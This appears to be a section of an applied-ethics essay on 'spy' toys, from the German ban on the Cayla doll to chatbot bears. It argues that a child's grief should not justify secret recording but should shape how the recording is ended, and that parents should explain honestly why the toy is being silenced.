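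### What the loss of the doll should count for

Conradis (2017), in *Regulator tells parents to destroy 'spy' doll*, reported on the German regulator's warning to parents who already had a Cayla when the doll was banned. The regulator did not plan proceedings against them or ask shops for information about buyers. It assumed parents would make sure the doll was no longer a danger. Its announcement mentioned children's privacy several times but did not include advice on what to tell a child who was about to lose the doll.

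The child's grief at losing her doll should count for nothing in deciding whether anyone may go on recording her. Otherwise a company could secretly record children for as long as they loved its products, and the child who loved her doll most would have the least protection. Her parents also can't justify the secret recording by pointing out that she is happy.

The child's distress should count heavily in deciding how to end the recording. Destroying the doll is the most drastic method and seldom the only one. Cayla's electronics made it a surveillance device, and without them it would have been an ordinary doll that a child could still take to bed. Some current toys have chatbots that are easy to remove or turn off. Giella notes that the chatbot in FoloToy's bears is in a removable box, and that the 2026 version of Miko 3 lets parents turn its chatbot off. The girl would lose the conversations,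 and a silent bear might disturb her at first, but she could still hug it. Parents who can remove the chatbot but throw the bear away instead cause distress for no good reason.

The loss could even justify keeping the bear's voice, if her parents can fix the problem. Suppose the recordings stay inside the bear, it deletes them every evening, and the only fault is that nobody has told her about them. Then her parents can tell her in words a five-year-old understands and let her decide what to say to it. That ends the secrecy without taking anything away. But if the company can't say who has access to her conversations, her parents should disconnect the bear whether or not she cries.

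They should also be honest about why. Telling her that the bear walked away would protect her from one deception with another, and she would lose the chance to object or say goodbye. They could say, "It was telling other people what you said, and we didn't like that," which is short enough for a five-year-old. If she says she doesn't mind, her parents can take that seriously as evidence of how much she will miss the bear, but they shouldn't treat it as consent.

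The burden of putting things right falls mostly on the child, who did nothing wrong, and on her parents, who may have bought the toy in good faith. The maker is better placed to reduce that burden, by designing a bear that still does something offline and by offering a refund without requiring the family to send the bear back. If the parents have to return it to get their $99, they also have to explain to their daughter why they are sending her friend away.
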